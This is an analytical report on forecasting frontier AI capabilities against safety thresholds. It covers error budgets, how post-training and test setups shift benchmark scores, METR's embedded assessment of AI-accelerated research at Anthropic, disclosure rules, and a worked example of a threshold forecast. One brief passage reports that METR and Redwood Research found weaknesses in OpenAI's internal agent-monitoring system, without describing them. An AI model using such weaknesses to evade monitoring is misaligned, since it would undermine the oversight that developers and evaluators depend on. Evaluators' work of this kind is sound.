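Different recipes have different ceilings, however, and small technical details can matter. In one recipe, using 32-bit arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, equivalent to between 2 and 5 ECI points. Methods that did best in short runs sometimes fell behind in long ones. A developer can find these differences with trial runs, but an outsider would not know which recipe the company had chosen.

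These forecasts were for new problems from the same collection as the training problems. Cheng and colleagues tested whether such forecasts also work for other subjects. They trained one copy of a Qwen model on mathematics and another on mathematics with some coding. They fitted curves to the first 200 rounds, then continued training to round 350, nearly doubling the compute. The forecasts stayed accurate for mathematics but were much less reliable for coding and planning.

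They also compared Khatri's curve with a simpler formula that has no ceiling, in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Over the first 200 rounds the two were often almost indistinguishable, so a developer looking only at those rounds could not have told whether a run would level off. After that, the run on mathematics alone followed the formula without a ceiling more closely, while the run with added coding began to level off.

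Success at the practised tasks is also a poor guide to other abilities. After training on the same mathematics problems, the Qwen model's scores and those of a Gemma model from Google moved in opposite directions on many tests in other subjects. A company planning a large run on software tasks may therefore know fairly well how good its model will become at software, but have little idea how the run will affect the model's knowledge of virology.

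### Predicting the gain from the pretrained model

The developer can also try to forecast the gain before reinforcement learning starts. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small language models on human chess games and then used reinforcement learning to teach them chess puzzles. In 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the results followed this pattern:

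score = f(loss) + g × log₁₀(C / C₀)

Here f converts the pretraining loss into a score at a reference amount of reinforcement learning, C₀, and C is the amount used. The gain per tenfold increase, g, was larger for models pretrained on more data. Ranking the models by loss gave almost the same order as ranking them by their later scores, with a correlation of 0.93 to 0.99. A mathematics model with 1 billion parameters followed a similar pattern.

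All these models went through the same post-training recipe, so the study describes a forecaster who knows the post-training plan. An outsider with a leaked loss value would know the first term of the formula but would have to guess C and g.

A check that takes less compute is to let the pretrained model attempt each problem many times. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that the more problems a model solved at least once, the more it generally solved after reinforcement learning. This check doesn't work for agents, because pretrained models usually can't operate the tools, so they score near zero. In small trial runs, hints address this problem.

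Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026), in *Before They Can Solve*, a study by the chip company Nvidia, get around this by borrowing successful attempts from finished models. They replay an attempt at a software repair, run the task's tests after every change to the code, and find the first change that makes the tests pass. They then stop just before that change and test the pretrained model in three ways:

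- They measure the probability it gives to the successful change.
- They ask it to pick that change from a list that includes failed ones.
- They let it write its own next step up to 16 times and check whether any version passes.

For ten open models, the rankings from these tests closely matched the rankings of the finished models on SWE-Bench Verified, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.99. Ordinary coding tests were far less reliable. Scores on HumanEval, the programming problems OpenAI used to forecast GPT-4, had a correlation of −0.39 with the later results, so pretrained models that scored higher on it tended to make slightly worse agents.

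A developer can use this to choose which checkpoint to post-train, but a correct ranking doesn't give the size of the gain. Forecasts for individual problems are much weaker. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) tried to predict which problems a new run would improve. The best predictor, an existing post-trained version of the same base model, had a correlation of 0.37, which explains only about 14% of the variation. The best signal from the base model itself had a correlation of 0.28. Weak forecasts for individual problems matter for a threshold such as OpenAI's Critical level for hacking, which a model could cross by learning to do one very hard task.

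### The secrecy around o1

Buck and Anders count the ten months of secrecy about o1 from November 2023, when reports of an OpenAI method called Q* appeared. Outsiders knew the method's name and had heard a rumour that it helped with reasoning, but they did not know whether it would work on a large scale, how much it would help or when OpenAI would release it.

For most of that time, ignoring the rumour did not make forecasts less accurate. The record ECI score was 126 in November 2023 and 130 the following summer, an ordinary rate of progress. The forecasting error appeared suddenly. By December 2024, o1 was 7.5 points above the best model without extended reasoning. Such models had been improving by 6 points a year, so o1's lead was equal to about 15 months of their progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that METR's estimate of how long a task AI can complete also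 began rising 40% faster in October 2024.

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 after a far larger pretraining run than GPT-4's, scored 137.6, 5 points below o1. Even an outsider who had known everything about that run would have put OpenAI's best score much too low without knowing about Q*.

OpenAI's staff could watch the method's results improve during 2024, although they may not have known in November 2023 how much it would eventually help. Inside information can also lower a forecast. Buck and Anders believe OpenAI's staff learned long before outsiders that scaling up reinforcement learning on multi-step agent tasks would not be enough for massive gains. Rival companies can also lack inside information. Buck and Anders have heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors already knew about training models to reason.

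### One model, two scores

Even after release, a model's score depends on how testers set up the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple video games whose rules players must work out for themselves. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists GPT-6.2 at 100% in November 2026, a score achieved with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, according to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), which quotes ARC Prize.

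The two setups differ mainly in what information the model keeps between moves. The standard setup keeps only the notes the model writes, while the adapted one keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the earlier GPT-6 Astra at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning the model does before answering.

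| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Reasoning effort made a large difference in the standard setup and almost none in the adapted one, so an analyst can't estimate separate corrections for setup and effort and then add them.

The company itself can misjudge these effects. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says that staff were puzzled when GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. They reviewed its attempts and found that the standard setup discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the history grew long. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Converted using the slopes of ARC-AGI and WeirdML, that gain equals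 7 to 17 ECI points, more than DeepSeek-V3 gained from the addition of extended reasoning.

OpenAI knew how it had trained the model to manage its memory, which made the cause easier to find. Outsiders would have had to guess, and anyone who took 7.8% at face value would have badly underestimated what the next model could do with its own developer's tools.

The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on how many attempts the model gets. Cheng and colleagues found that it often raised the share of problems a model solved on the first try while lowering the share it solved at least once in 1,024 tries. On one planning task both rose, the first-try rate from 3.8% to 9.9% and the 1,024-try rate from 34% to 51%. A hacker who can easily retry cares about the second rate, which may fall even when a forecast correctly predicts that the first will rise.

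### Which score a threshold refers to

A rule requiring stronger safeguards at 90% on ARC-AGI-3 would apply to GPT-6.2 Astra under one test setup but not the other. ARC Prize defends both setups. It uses the standard one to compare models from different companies on equal terms, while the adapted one measures what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize also made the point about equal terms in reply to OpenAI.

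The higher score is usually the right one for judging a dangerous capability, because an attacker will use whatever setup works best. The standard setup still helps a forecaster see improvement between models. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both scored at or near 100% on the adapted setup, which left little or no room for improvement, while the score on the standard setup rose from 62.7% to 70.3%.

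Better setups may appear after a model's release. Davidson and colleagues point out that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, so many people besides the developer could add new abilities later. This applies most to open-weight models. Anyone with the hardware could fine-tune Kimi K3.1 Pro on the kind of security tasks that Moonshot removed. Customers can still build better tools around a closed model, but the developer can monitor or block them.

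Davidson and colleagues suggest a *safety buffer*, meaning that the developer introduces safeguards at a lower level of ability than the level it considers dangerous. A compute-equivalent gain of 5 would justify a buffer of about 6 ECI points. In the earlier example, the threshold was 4 points above the central estimate, s was 6, and the chance of crossing was 25%. A 6-point buffer would move the threshold for safeguards to 2 points below the central estimate and raise the chance of crossing it to 63%.

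### The size of the error

Most of an outsider's error about post-training and testing comes from not knowing the amount of reinforcement learning, the recipe and choice of tasks, and the test setup. The ECI rose by 4.4 points from o1 to o3 while the compute for reinforcement learning grew about tenfold. If that rate holds, and an outsider knows the planned compute to within a factor of 10 with 90% confidence, the resulting error has a standard deviation of 2.7 points. For the recipe and choice of tasks, 2 points seems reasonable, because leading companies' recipes probably differ less than the best and worst in Khatri and colleagues' tests. The test setup can shift a single benchmark by far more than that, but much of the effect averages out over the many benchmarks in the index, so 1.5 points is enough. The combined standard deviation is 3.7 points.

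Subtracting the earlier estimates from the total variance gives a similar figure. A typical forecast has a variance of 36, of which compute, architecture and data account for about 16 and measurement error in a new model's score for about 4. That leaves 16, or a standard deviation of 4 points. The larger of the two figures is safer because it leaves a little room for another surprise like o1.

The developer knows its own plan and preferred test setup, and once a run is under way it can predict the score on practised tasks fairly well. Before the run starts, it doesn't know whether the gains will level off or carry over to other subjects. If the developer's error is about 2.5 points, then 6 of the 16 units of variance are uncertainty that insiders and outsiders share, and the other 10 come from what only insiders know. Learning the plan and the test setup would reduce the standard deviation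 of the whole forecast from 4.9 points to 3.7 for an outsider who already knew the pretraining loss.

The choice of tasks and tools matters much more for a single dangerous field than for general ability. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability jumped after further post-training. The total variance for a single field is 64, and subtracting the same measurement error and the field's larger errors for compute, architecture and data leaves 31. Not knowing the post-training plan and testing conditions therefore adds an error with a standard deviation of about 4 ECI points for general ability and 5.5 for one dangerous field.

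## What outside evaluators learned when given inside access

Most of the evidence so far on the value of inside information comes from studies of open models. The closest thing to a direct test took place at Anthropic, where staff from the nonprofit evaluator METR worked with the company's private records from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR published the findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

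### What METR saw

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary of the assessment, reports that the work took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and staff use of AI. It took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

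*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic provided. The list includes metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, scores for unreleased models, and forecasts of a future model's metrics. An outside analyst normally has to guess nearly all of this.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR got more access than it had expected, but that Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on the company's scores and could not check whether better elicitation would raise them. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion.

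One of the most useful facts METR obtained was the date each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees. With these dates, METR could put models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the public ones.

### A pace of about twice the earlier rate

METR measured the pace of progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. It compared the rise in scores since October 2025 with the rise between March 2024 and October 2025.

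| Estimate | Recent pace as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 |
| 95% interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index, which matter at least as much. A model's rating depends on the difficulty the index assigns to its tasks. If the newest models differ mainly in their scores on a few very hard benchmarks, and those benchmarks are closer in difficulty than the main analysis assumes, then the newest models have gained fewer points and the acceleration is smaller. Brinsa reports that most of METR's alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well,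 so the data could not show which were right. Anthropic's models also now get nearly full marks on many of its benchmarks, which leaves fewer tests to separate them.

METR said the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

The overall judgment also drew on private evidence that METR could not publish. Most of the team, but not everyone, agreed with the judgment. It applies only to well-specified tasks, where a tester can grade the answer, and METR is uncertain how far the gains carry over to messier work.

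All these figures describe how fast Anthropic's models are improving, and none forecasts what one model will be able to do. Using them in such a forecast requires converting the multiples to points. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026), a LessWrong commentator who redrew METR's chart, gives the recent trend as 29 AECI points a year, which puts the earlier pace at about 15. Progress over the next year would then be 20 points at a multiple of 1.3 and 46 points at a multiple of 3. If those two figures are treated as the ends of a 90% interval, uncertainty about the pace alone gives a forecast a standard deviation of about 8 points a year ahead and 4 points six months ahead.

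The earlier test of simple trend extrapolation found typical errors of about 7 and 5 points at the same forecast distances. Even after eleven weeks of access, METR's longer forecast was therefore no more certain than past extrapolations from public scores. The comparison is rough, because METR did not offer its range as a formal interval and the public errors come from only five forecasts. But it suggests that when the pace of progress is changing, people with and without inside access share much of the uncertainty about next year's models.

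### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. AI mostly helped by assisting human researchers. It could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without them, although staff described early signs of it doing so.

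One researcher told METR in an interview that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, but now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speedup. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

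A twelvefold gain for researchers and a doubled pace of progress are less inconsistent than they look. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. The argument has three steps:

1. Capabilities depend on both training compute and the efficiency of the recipe. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency has to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times.
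2. Finding efficiency gains takes both researchers' work and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' work has to speed up by the square of that figure. Allowing for uncertainty about the speedup and AI's share of it, Cotra puts this at 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the gain has to be larger still, perhaps 10 times.

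The growth rates used earlier, fivefold a year for compute and 7.5-fold for efficiency, give a similar answer for the first step. Their natural logarithms are 1.6 and 2.0, which sum to 3.6. For the total to double to 7.2 while compute stays at 1.6, efficiency must contribute 5.6, which is 2.8 times its old rate.

An outsider could have applied the same arithmetic to public data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, and warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. From that figure alone, Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, inferred in July that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output, although some colleagues disagreed. If output only doubled, efficiency would improve √2, or about 1.4, times as fast, and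 the overall pace would be about 1.2 times the old one. This lower bound is far below what METR found four months later.

### The same speedup, arriving later

nostalgebraist disputes the explanation for the acceleration, suspecting that it is the boost from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI got in 2024, reaching Anthropic about a year later. Anthropic's break is visible in the ordinary ECI, without any private data.

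If AI assistance had doubled the pace on top of the gain from reasoning models, nostalgebraist argues, the frontier should now be moving about four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company's pace doubled only once, at a different time. Nobody credits OpenAI's doubling to coding agents, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough.

This is a serious objection because it concerns only the cause of what METR measured, not the accuracy of the measurements. It also shows that a company's pace can double without much help from AI, so the doubling alone is weak evidence that AI helped much.

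But large-scale reinforcement learning probably can't explain everything, because Anthropic's pretraining loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, and Kaplan found that such training at the company hardly changed the loss. Something else must have improved the base models, possibly AI assistance, ordinary research or a larger model. dprkay expected a jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger class of model, followed by a moderate acceleration from using it internally. A jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the one before Mythos fits the chart quite well.

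Future models should help distinguish these explanations. If the break came from reinforcement learning, Anthropic's pace should stay near its new level, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI is now doing much of the work, the pace should keep rising as the models improve, unless new ideas become harder to find just as quickly. METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the recent speedup would also help, but Anthropic redacted them.

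### Three accounts of one threshold

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for AI research at the point where automation has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. The company, its evaluator and outside readers described its position relative to that threshold differently.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic's public risk report | Research is significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2 |
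| August | The private version of the report | The central estimate is just below 2, and more likely too high than too low, but exceeding 2 is plausible |
| Early November | Anthropic's filing for its share sale | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR | It is plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the early-warning threshold |
| 6 November | Cotra | The threshold appears to have been crossed |

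The public report did contain some warning. It disclosed that Claude wrote a large majority of the code Anthropic merged into its products, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) noted at the time. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but less confidently, because its models had become too capable for its best tests. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had revealed a lot it did not have to.

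Even so, the public wording left out the most useful fact, which was how close the estimate was to the threshold. "Not yet by a factor of 2" could describe an estimate of 1.3 or 1.95. An outsider who assumed 1.3 would have thought the threshold was well off, while a reader of the private version knew it might already have been crossed. If the central estimate was 1.95 and the error had a standard deviation of 0.3, the chance of exceeding 2 was about 43%. Anthropic's view that its estimate was more likely too high would lower that somewhat. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

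METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. METR disagreed with Anthropic about the threshold, which is meant to give warning before the risk becomes high.

More precise data might not have settled whether the threshold had been crossed. When the central estimate is almost exactly at a threshold, the chance of having crossed it is close to 50%, however small the standard deviation. The answer also depends on how the policy's wording is read. If AI caused 80% of a rise from 1 to 1.9, then AI alone raised the pace to only 1.72. Cotra reads the policy as requiring that the overall pace has doubled and that AI is a plausible cause, which is easier to satisfy than a doubling from AI alone. Cotra also notes that the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate before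 AI contributed much. METR warned that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case the true multiple is lower than it appears.

Earlier in the year, outside evidence had been enough. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report, which argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the report relied heavily on private evidence, including internal research tests, monitoring for acceleration and a staff survey. METR found the survey too small and its questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but agreed because its own tests, and the absence of any public report of the model automating a key field,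 supported it. This cruder evidence gave the right answer because Opus 4.6 was far enough below the threshold.

### Is inside access worth only 2.5 months?

Buck and Anders estimate that a job at a frontier company is worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future, which suggests a small gap between insiders and outsiders. They give several reasons for the low figure. Employees learn the secrets of one company and hear about the others by rumour, much as outsiders do. Few important facts seem to be widely known across the companies but not public. Open-weight models are not far behind and reveal much of how training works. ChatGPT's success and DeepSeek-V3 also surprised insiders.

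METR's assessment adds better examples of what insiders don't know. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speedup came from AI. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. The August risk report also disclosed a gap in one of Anthropic's safety classifiers that the company had missed for eleven months.

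The disclosures of late 2026 suggest that some kinds of facts reach the public sooner than others. News about the latest models' capabilities now arrives quickly. OpenAI took no more than a day to announce its view that Astra might be at the Critical level. On METR's chart, two unreleased Anthropic models score 1.6 to 1.7 points higher than public models with the same dates, a gap that dprkay equates to three weeks of progress.

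News about trends takes much longer to reach outsiders. OpenAI's loss began falling faster around February 2026, and the company published the figures nine months later. Anthropic's acceleration began around October 2025, and METR confirmed it thirteen months later. Insiders could not have recognised either change immediately, because it takes several models to reveal a new trend, but they could see each new data point as it arrived.

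Outsiders already had some information about Anthropic. Mowshowitz points out that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report, listed a speedup of at least 1.5, and a card for a Haiku model listed about 1.7. Adding the latest internal models raised the figure only to 1.9. Mowshowitz was surprised that so many people, including METR's own team, were surprised. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

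The unreleased models changed the interpretation more than the number. Mowshowitz acknowledges that a reader with only the public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had not otherwise changed. The internal scores made that argument very hard to maintain. This matters for a forecast because progress returns to its old pace after a single jump.

The extrapolation errors estimated in earlier sections are about 5 points at six months and 7 at a year. These correspond to variances of 25 and 49, so each extra month adds about 4 to the variance. The estimated 2.5 months of foresight would therefore remove about 10, lowering the standard deviation of a typical forecast from 6 points to 5.1. Learning a company's pretraining loss, post-training plan and test setup would lower it to 3.7. That removes 22 from the variance, as much as waiting five or six months would.

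For forecasting one company's next model, that company's files appear to be worth about twice what Buck and Anders estimated. The two results are compatible because their estimate covers the whole field and measures usefulness for safety. An ordinary employee would also see only part of those files.

The same number of months also brings more progress than it used to. At 15 points a year, 2.5 months of progress is about 3 points, and at 29 points a year it is about 6. Buck and Anders expected something like this. They thought competition would shrink the insiders' advantage in the near term by forcing companies to release models quickly. But if AI sped up one company's research enough to give it a secure lead, that company could keep its best models to itself, and the advantage would grow again.

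### Who now receives which inputs

The public gets only what companies choose to publish, which by December 2026 included some loss figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. Regulators are legally entitled to some information. The risk reports that developers send to California under SB 53 cover unreleased models but need not include any training metrics.

The EU AI Act requires companies to disclose more of the inputs a forecaster wants. A company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market must keep technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. It must also publish a summary of the training content. If training will take more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning this. A forecaster would learn very little about a frontier model from that notice, since training GPT-4.5 probably took about 26 times the threshold.

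| Input | Public | EU AI Office | METR at Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Seldom published | In the documentation | Yes |
| Architecture and size | Seldom published for closed models | In the documentation | Not on METR's list |
| Data | A general summary | Type, origin and selection | Not on METR's list |
| Pretraining results | A few loss figures | Not specifically required | Yes |
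| Scores of unreleased models | At the company's choice | Not required before release | Yes |
| Expected results of the next model | Hints from executives | Not required | Yes |

The documentation describes a model that has already been released, so it helps more with forecasting the next model than that one. Embedded evaluators can see results from unreleased models. So can government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which test some frontier models before release under agreements with the developers.

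The terms for embedded evaluators differ by company and have changed quickly. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an older agreement. They saw only Anthropic's internal risk report, and the company could have vetoed their review. Under terms that Anthropic announced in October 2026, METR staff get employee-like access and the company has no veto, although it can still require redactions.

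METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks at OpenAI looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents, and Bot Mutiny reports that they found some. That work concerned safeguards and would not have helped much with forecasting. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors, including METR, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each assessor has an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask them to delay publication.

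Rival states have no right to any of these inputs, so to get unpublished ones they depend on espionage, leaks, or a company or government choosing to share them.

### The right to publish

METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment. METR's only protection was the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. METR opened the assessment by disclosing that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

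A table in the assessment lists what METR saw but could not describe. According to Bot Mutiny, the list includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. These are the facts an outside analyst would need most. The algorithmic estimates would let an analyst separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more compute, and the details of bottlenecks would help show whether the faster pace can continue. Without them, outside analysts have only a chart of AECI scores and METR's assurance that the hidden evidence supports its interpretation of those scores.

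Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. Brinsa reports that McCandlish gave the same reason for the redactions and said the details were commercially sensitive.

The defence is partly convincing. If a particular way of using AI had doubled Anthropic's pace, publishing it would help every competitor, including reckless ones, and people worried about fast progress should not want that. But the argument is much stronger for methods than for results. Anthropic let METR publish scores for unreleased models under code names and published its own loss curve a month later, so it evidently considers some results safe to share. Outsiders can't tell how many of the redacted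 items were methods and how many were results.

METR did not endorse Anthropic's reasoning. It said the redactions left the public relying on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal". METR also disclosed some weaknesses in that judgment. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

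Earlier reviews caused less friction, probably because they used less inside information. METR read Anthropic's report with and without redactions and, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), found the redactions justified on balance. Jurkovic and colleagues' review was published without redactions, although Anthropic could have blocked it. The assessment with the deepest access lost the most evidence to redaction, which may be hard to avoid because the most informative records about a company's next model are also the ones a competitor would most like to have.

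One way around the problem is to show the evidence to someone who can check it without publishing it. Mowshowitz supports journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks legislators should want to see METR's full report.

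## A worked forecast of a threshold crossing

Suppose that on 3 December 2026 a fictional developer, Company X, has finished pretraining a new model and just begun reinforcement learning. It plans to release the model in early June 2027. A new law requires extra safeguards for any model that scores 180 or more on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and a public analyst wants to know how likely this model is to reach 180.

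Epoch AI's trend line stood at 168.8 on 3 December and rises by 14 points a year, so it will reach about 176 by the time of release. The analyst subtracts 3 points because Company X's models usually score that far below the line, as Anthropic's did. The analyst then adds 3 points because Claude Fable 5.2, the latest record holder, scored 6 points above the line, and the analyst guesses that half of that lead will last. The central estimate therefore stays at 176, which is 4 points below the threshold.

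### The error budget

The table collects the standard deviations from the earlier sections. Measured figures come from recorded data, inferred figures combine data with at least one guess, and assumed figures are mostly judgment. "Pretrained ability" covers compute, architecture and data together. The last four rows show how much error remains after an observer learns more.

| Source of error | Standard deviation | Variance | Basis |
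|---|---|---|---|
| Whole public forecast | 6 | 36 | Measured |
| Training compute | 3 | 9 | Inferred |
| Architecture and algorithms | 2 | 4 | Assumed |
| Data mixture | 1.8 | 3 | Inferred |
| Post-training and testing conditions | 4 | 16 | Inferred |
| Epoch's measurement of a new model | 2 | 4 | Measured |
| Pretrained ability, given the loss | 2 | 4 | Inferred |
| Pretrained ability, given checkpoint scores | 1 | 1 | Assumed |
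| Post-training, given the plan and test setup | 2.5 | 6 | Assumed |
| Post-training, given early results as well | 2 | 4 | Assumed |

The five parts add up to 36 only because the post-training figure is that total minus the other four. The total is based on just five past forecasts, which suggest an error of about 5 points at six months. Using 6 points instead allows for the small sample and the variation among one company's models.

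### Four observers

Each observer's variance is the sum of the variances from their uncertainty about pretrained ability, post-training and measurement. The fourth column gives the chance of crossing if everything they learn is as expected, so that the central estimate stays at 176. The last column gives the chance that their information settles the question, meaning that it moves the probability of crossing below 10% or above 90%.

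| Observer | Variance | Standard deviation | Chance of crossing | Chance of settling the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public analyst | 16 + 16 + 4 = 36 | 6.0 | 25% | 0% |
| Analyst with the loss | 4 + 16 + 4 = 24 | 4.9 | 21% | 26% |
| Analyst with checkpoint scores and post-training plan too | 1 + 6 + 4 = 11 | 3.3 | 11% | 53% |
| Developer | 1 + 4 + 4 = 9 | 3.0 | 9% | 58% |

Even the developer has a four-in-ten chance of still being unsure. Almost half of the variance left in its forecast comes from Epoch's measurement error, which no information in Company X's files could remove.

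In practice, new information will move the estimate. Suppose the loss is better than expected and raises the estimate to 179. The analyst who knows the loss now puts the chance of crossing at 42%. The checkpoint scores confirm that the pretrained model is strong, but the plan shows that Company X will do less reinforcement learning than its rivals, so the estimate falls to 177 and the chance to 18%. The developer can also see that the first weeks of reinforcement learning are going unusually well, so its estimate returns to 179 and the chance rises to 37%.

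The analyst with the plan ended up further from the developer's figure than the public analyst, who knew none of this and said 25%. More information makes forecasts better on average, but not every time. If Epoch rates the model at 178, the public analyst will also have a better Brier score than the developer, 0.06 against 0.14. Many such forecasts would be needed to show which is the better forecaster.

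### Revealing the inputs in a different order

The next table shows how much variance each input removes when the analyst learns the inputs in three different orders. Each column covers one order, shown in its heading.

| Input | Loss, compute, architecture, checkpoints, plan | Compute, architecture, loss, checkpoints, plan | Plan, checkpoints, loss, compute, architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 12 | 1 | 0 |
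| Training compute | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Architecture and algorithms | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Checkpoint scores | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| Post-training plan and test setup | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 25 | 25 | 25 |

The ones and zeros are rough guesses, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Loss, compute, architecture and checkpoint scores are all evidence about the same pretrained model, so whichever the analyst learns first accounts for most of the improvement in the forecast. Hu and colleagues found that average loss added nothing to a forecast based on earlier checkpoint scores, which supports the zero for loss in the last column.

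The plan is worth 10 in every order only because the budget treats post-training errors as independent of the others. OpenAI's use of less pretraining compute and more post-training for GPT-5 suggests that they may not be. Suppose the errors in compute and post-training, 3 and 4 points, have a correlation of −0.5. Their combined variance is 9 + 16 − 12 = 13. An analyst who learns the compute and adjusts the post-training estimate to match reduces the variance to 12, so the compute is worth 1 instead of 9. An analyst who learns the compute but leaves the post-training estimate alone raises the variance from 13 to 16.

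The correlation could also be positive, for example if a company that has just raised a lot of money spends more on everything. At +0.5 the combined variance would be 37, and learning the compute would reduce it by 25, again to 12.

### Changing the weakest assumptions

The table shows the chance of crossing under different assumptions, with the central estimate kept at 176.

| Change | Public analyst | Developer |
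|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 9% |
| Public error of 5 points, with all others reduced in proportion | 21% | 5% |
| Public error of 7 points, with all others increased in proportion | 28% | 13% |
| Developer can predict post-training only to within 3.5 points | 25% | 17% |
| Threshold described in words, with a reading error of 4 points | 29% | 21% |
| More very large and very small errors, with the same standard deviation | 20% | 7% |

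The public analyst's forecast is fairly robust, staying between 20% and 29%. The developer's forecast is always lower, but the gap shrinks a lot if developers' own post-training often surprises them or if the threshold is vague.

The last row uses a Student-t distribution with four degrees of freedom instead of a normal distribution. Epoch AI also uses Student-t distributions to calculate its intervals. A Student-t distribution puts more probability both close to the estimate and far from it, so crossing a threshold four points away becomes less likely. For a threshold 15 points above the estimate, the public analyst's probability of a crossing doubles from 0.6% to 1.2%.

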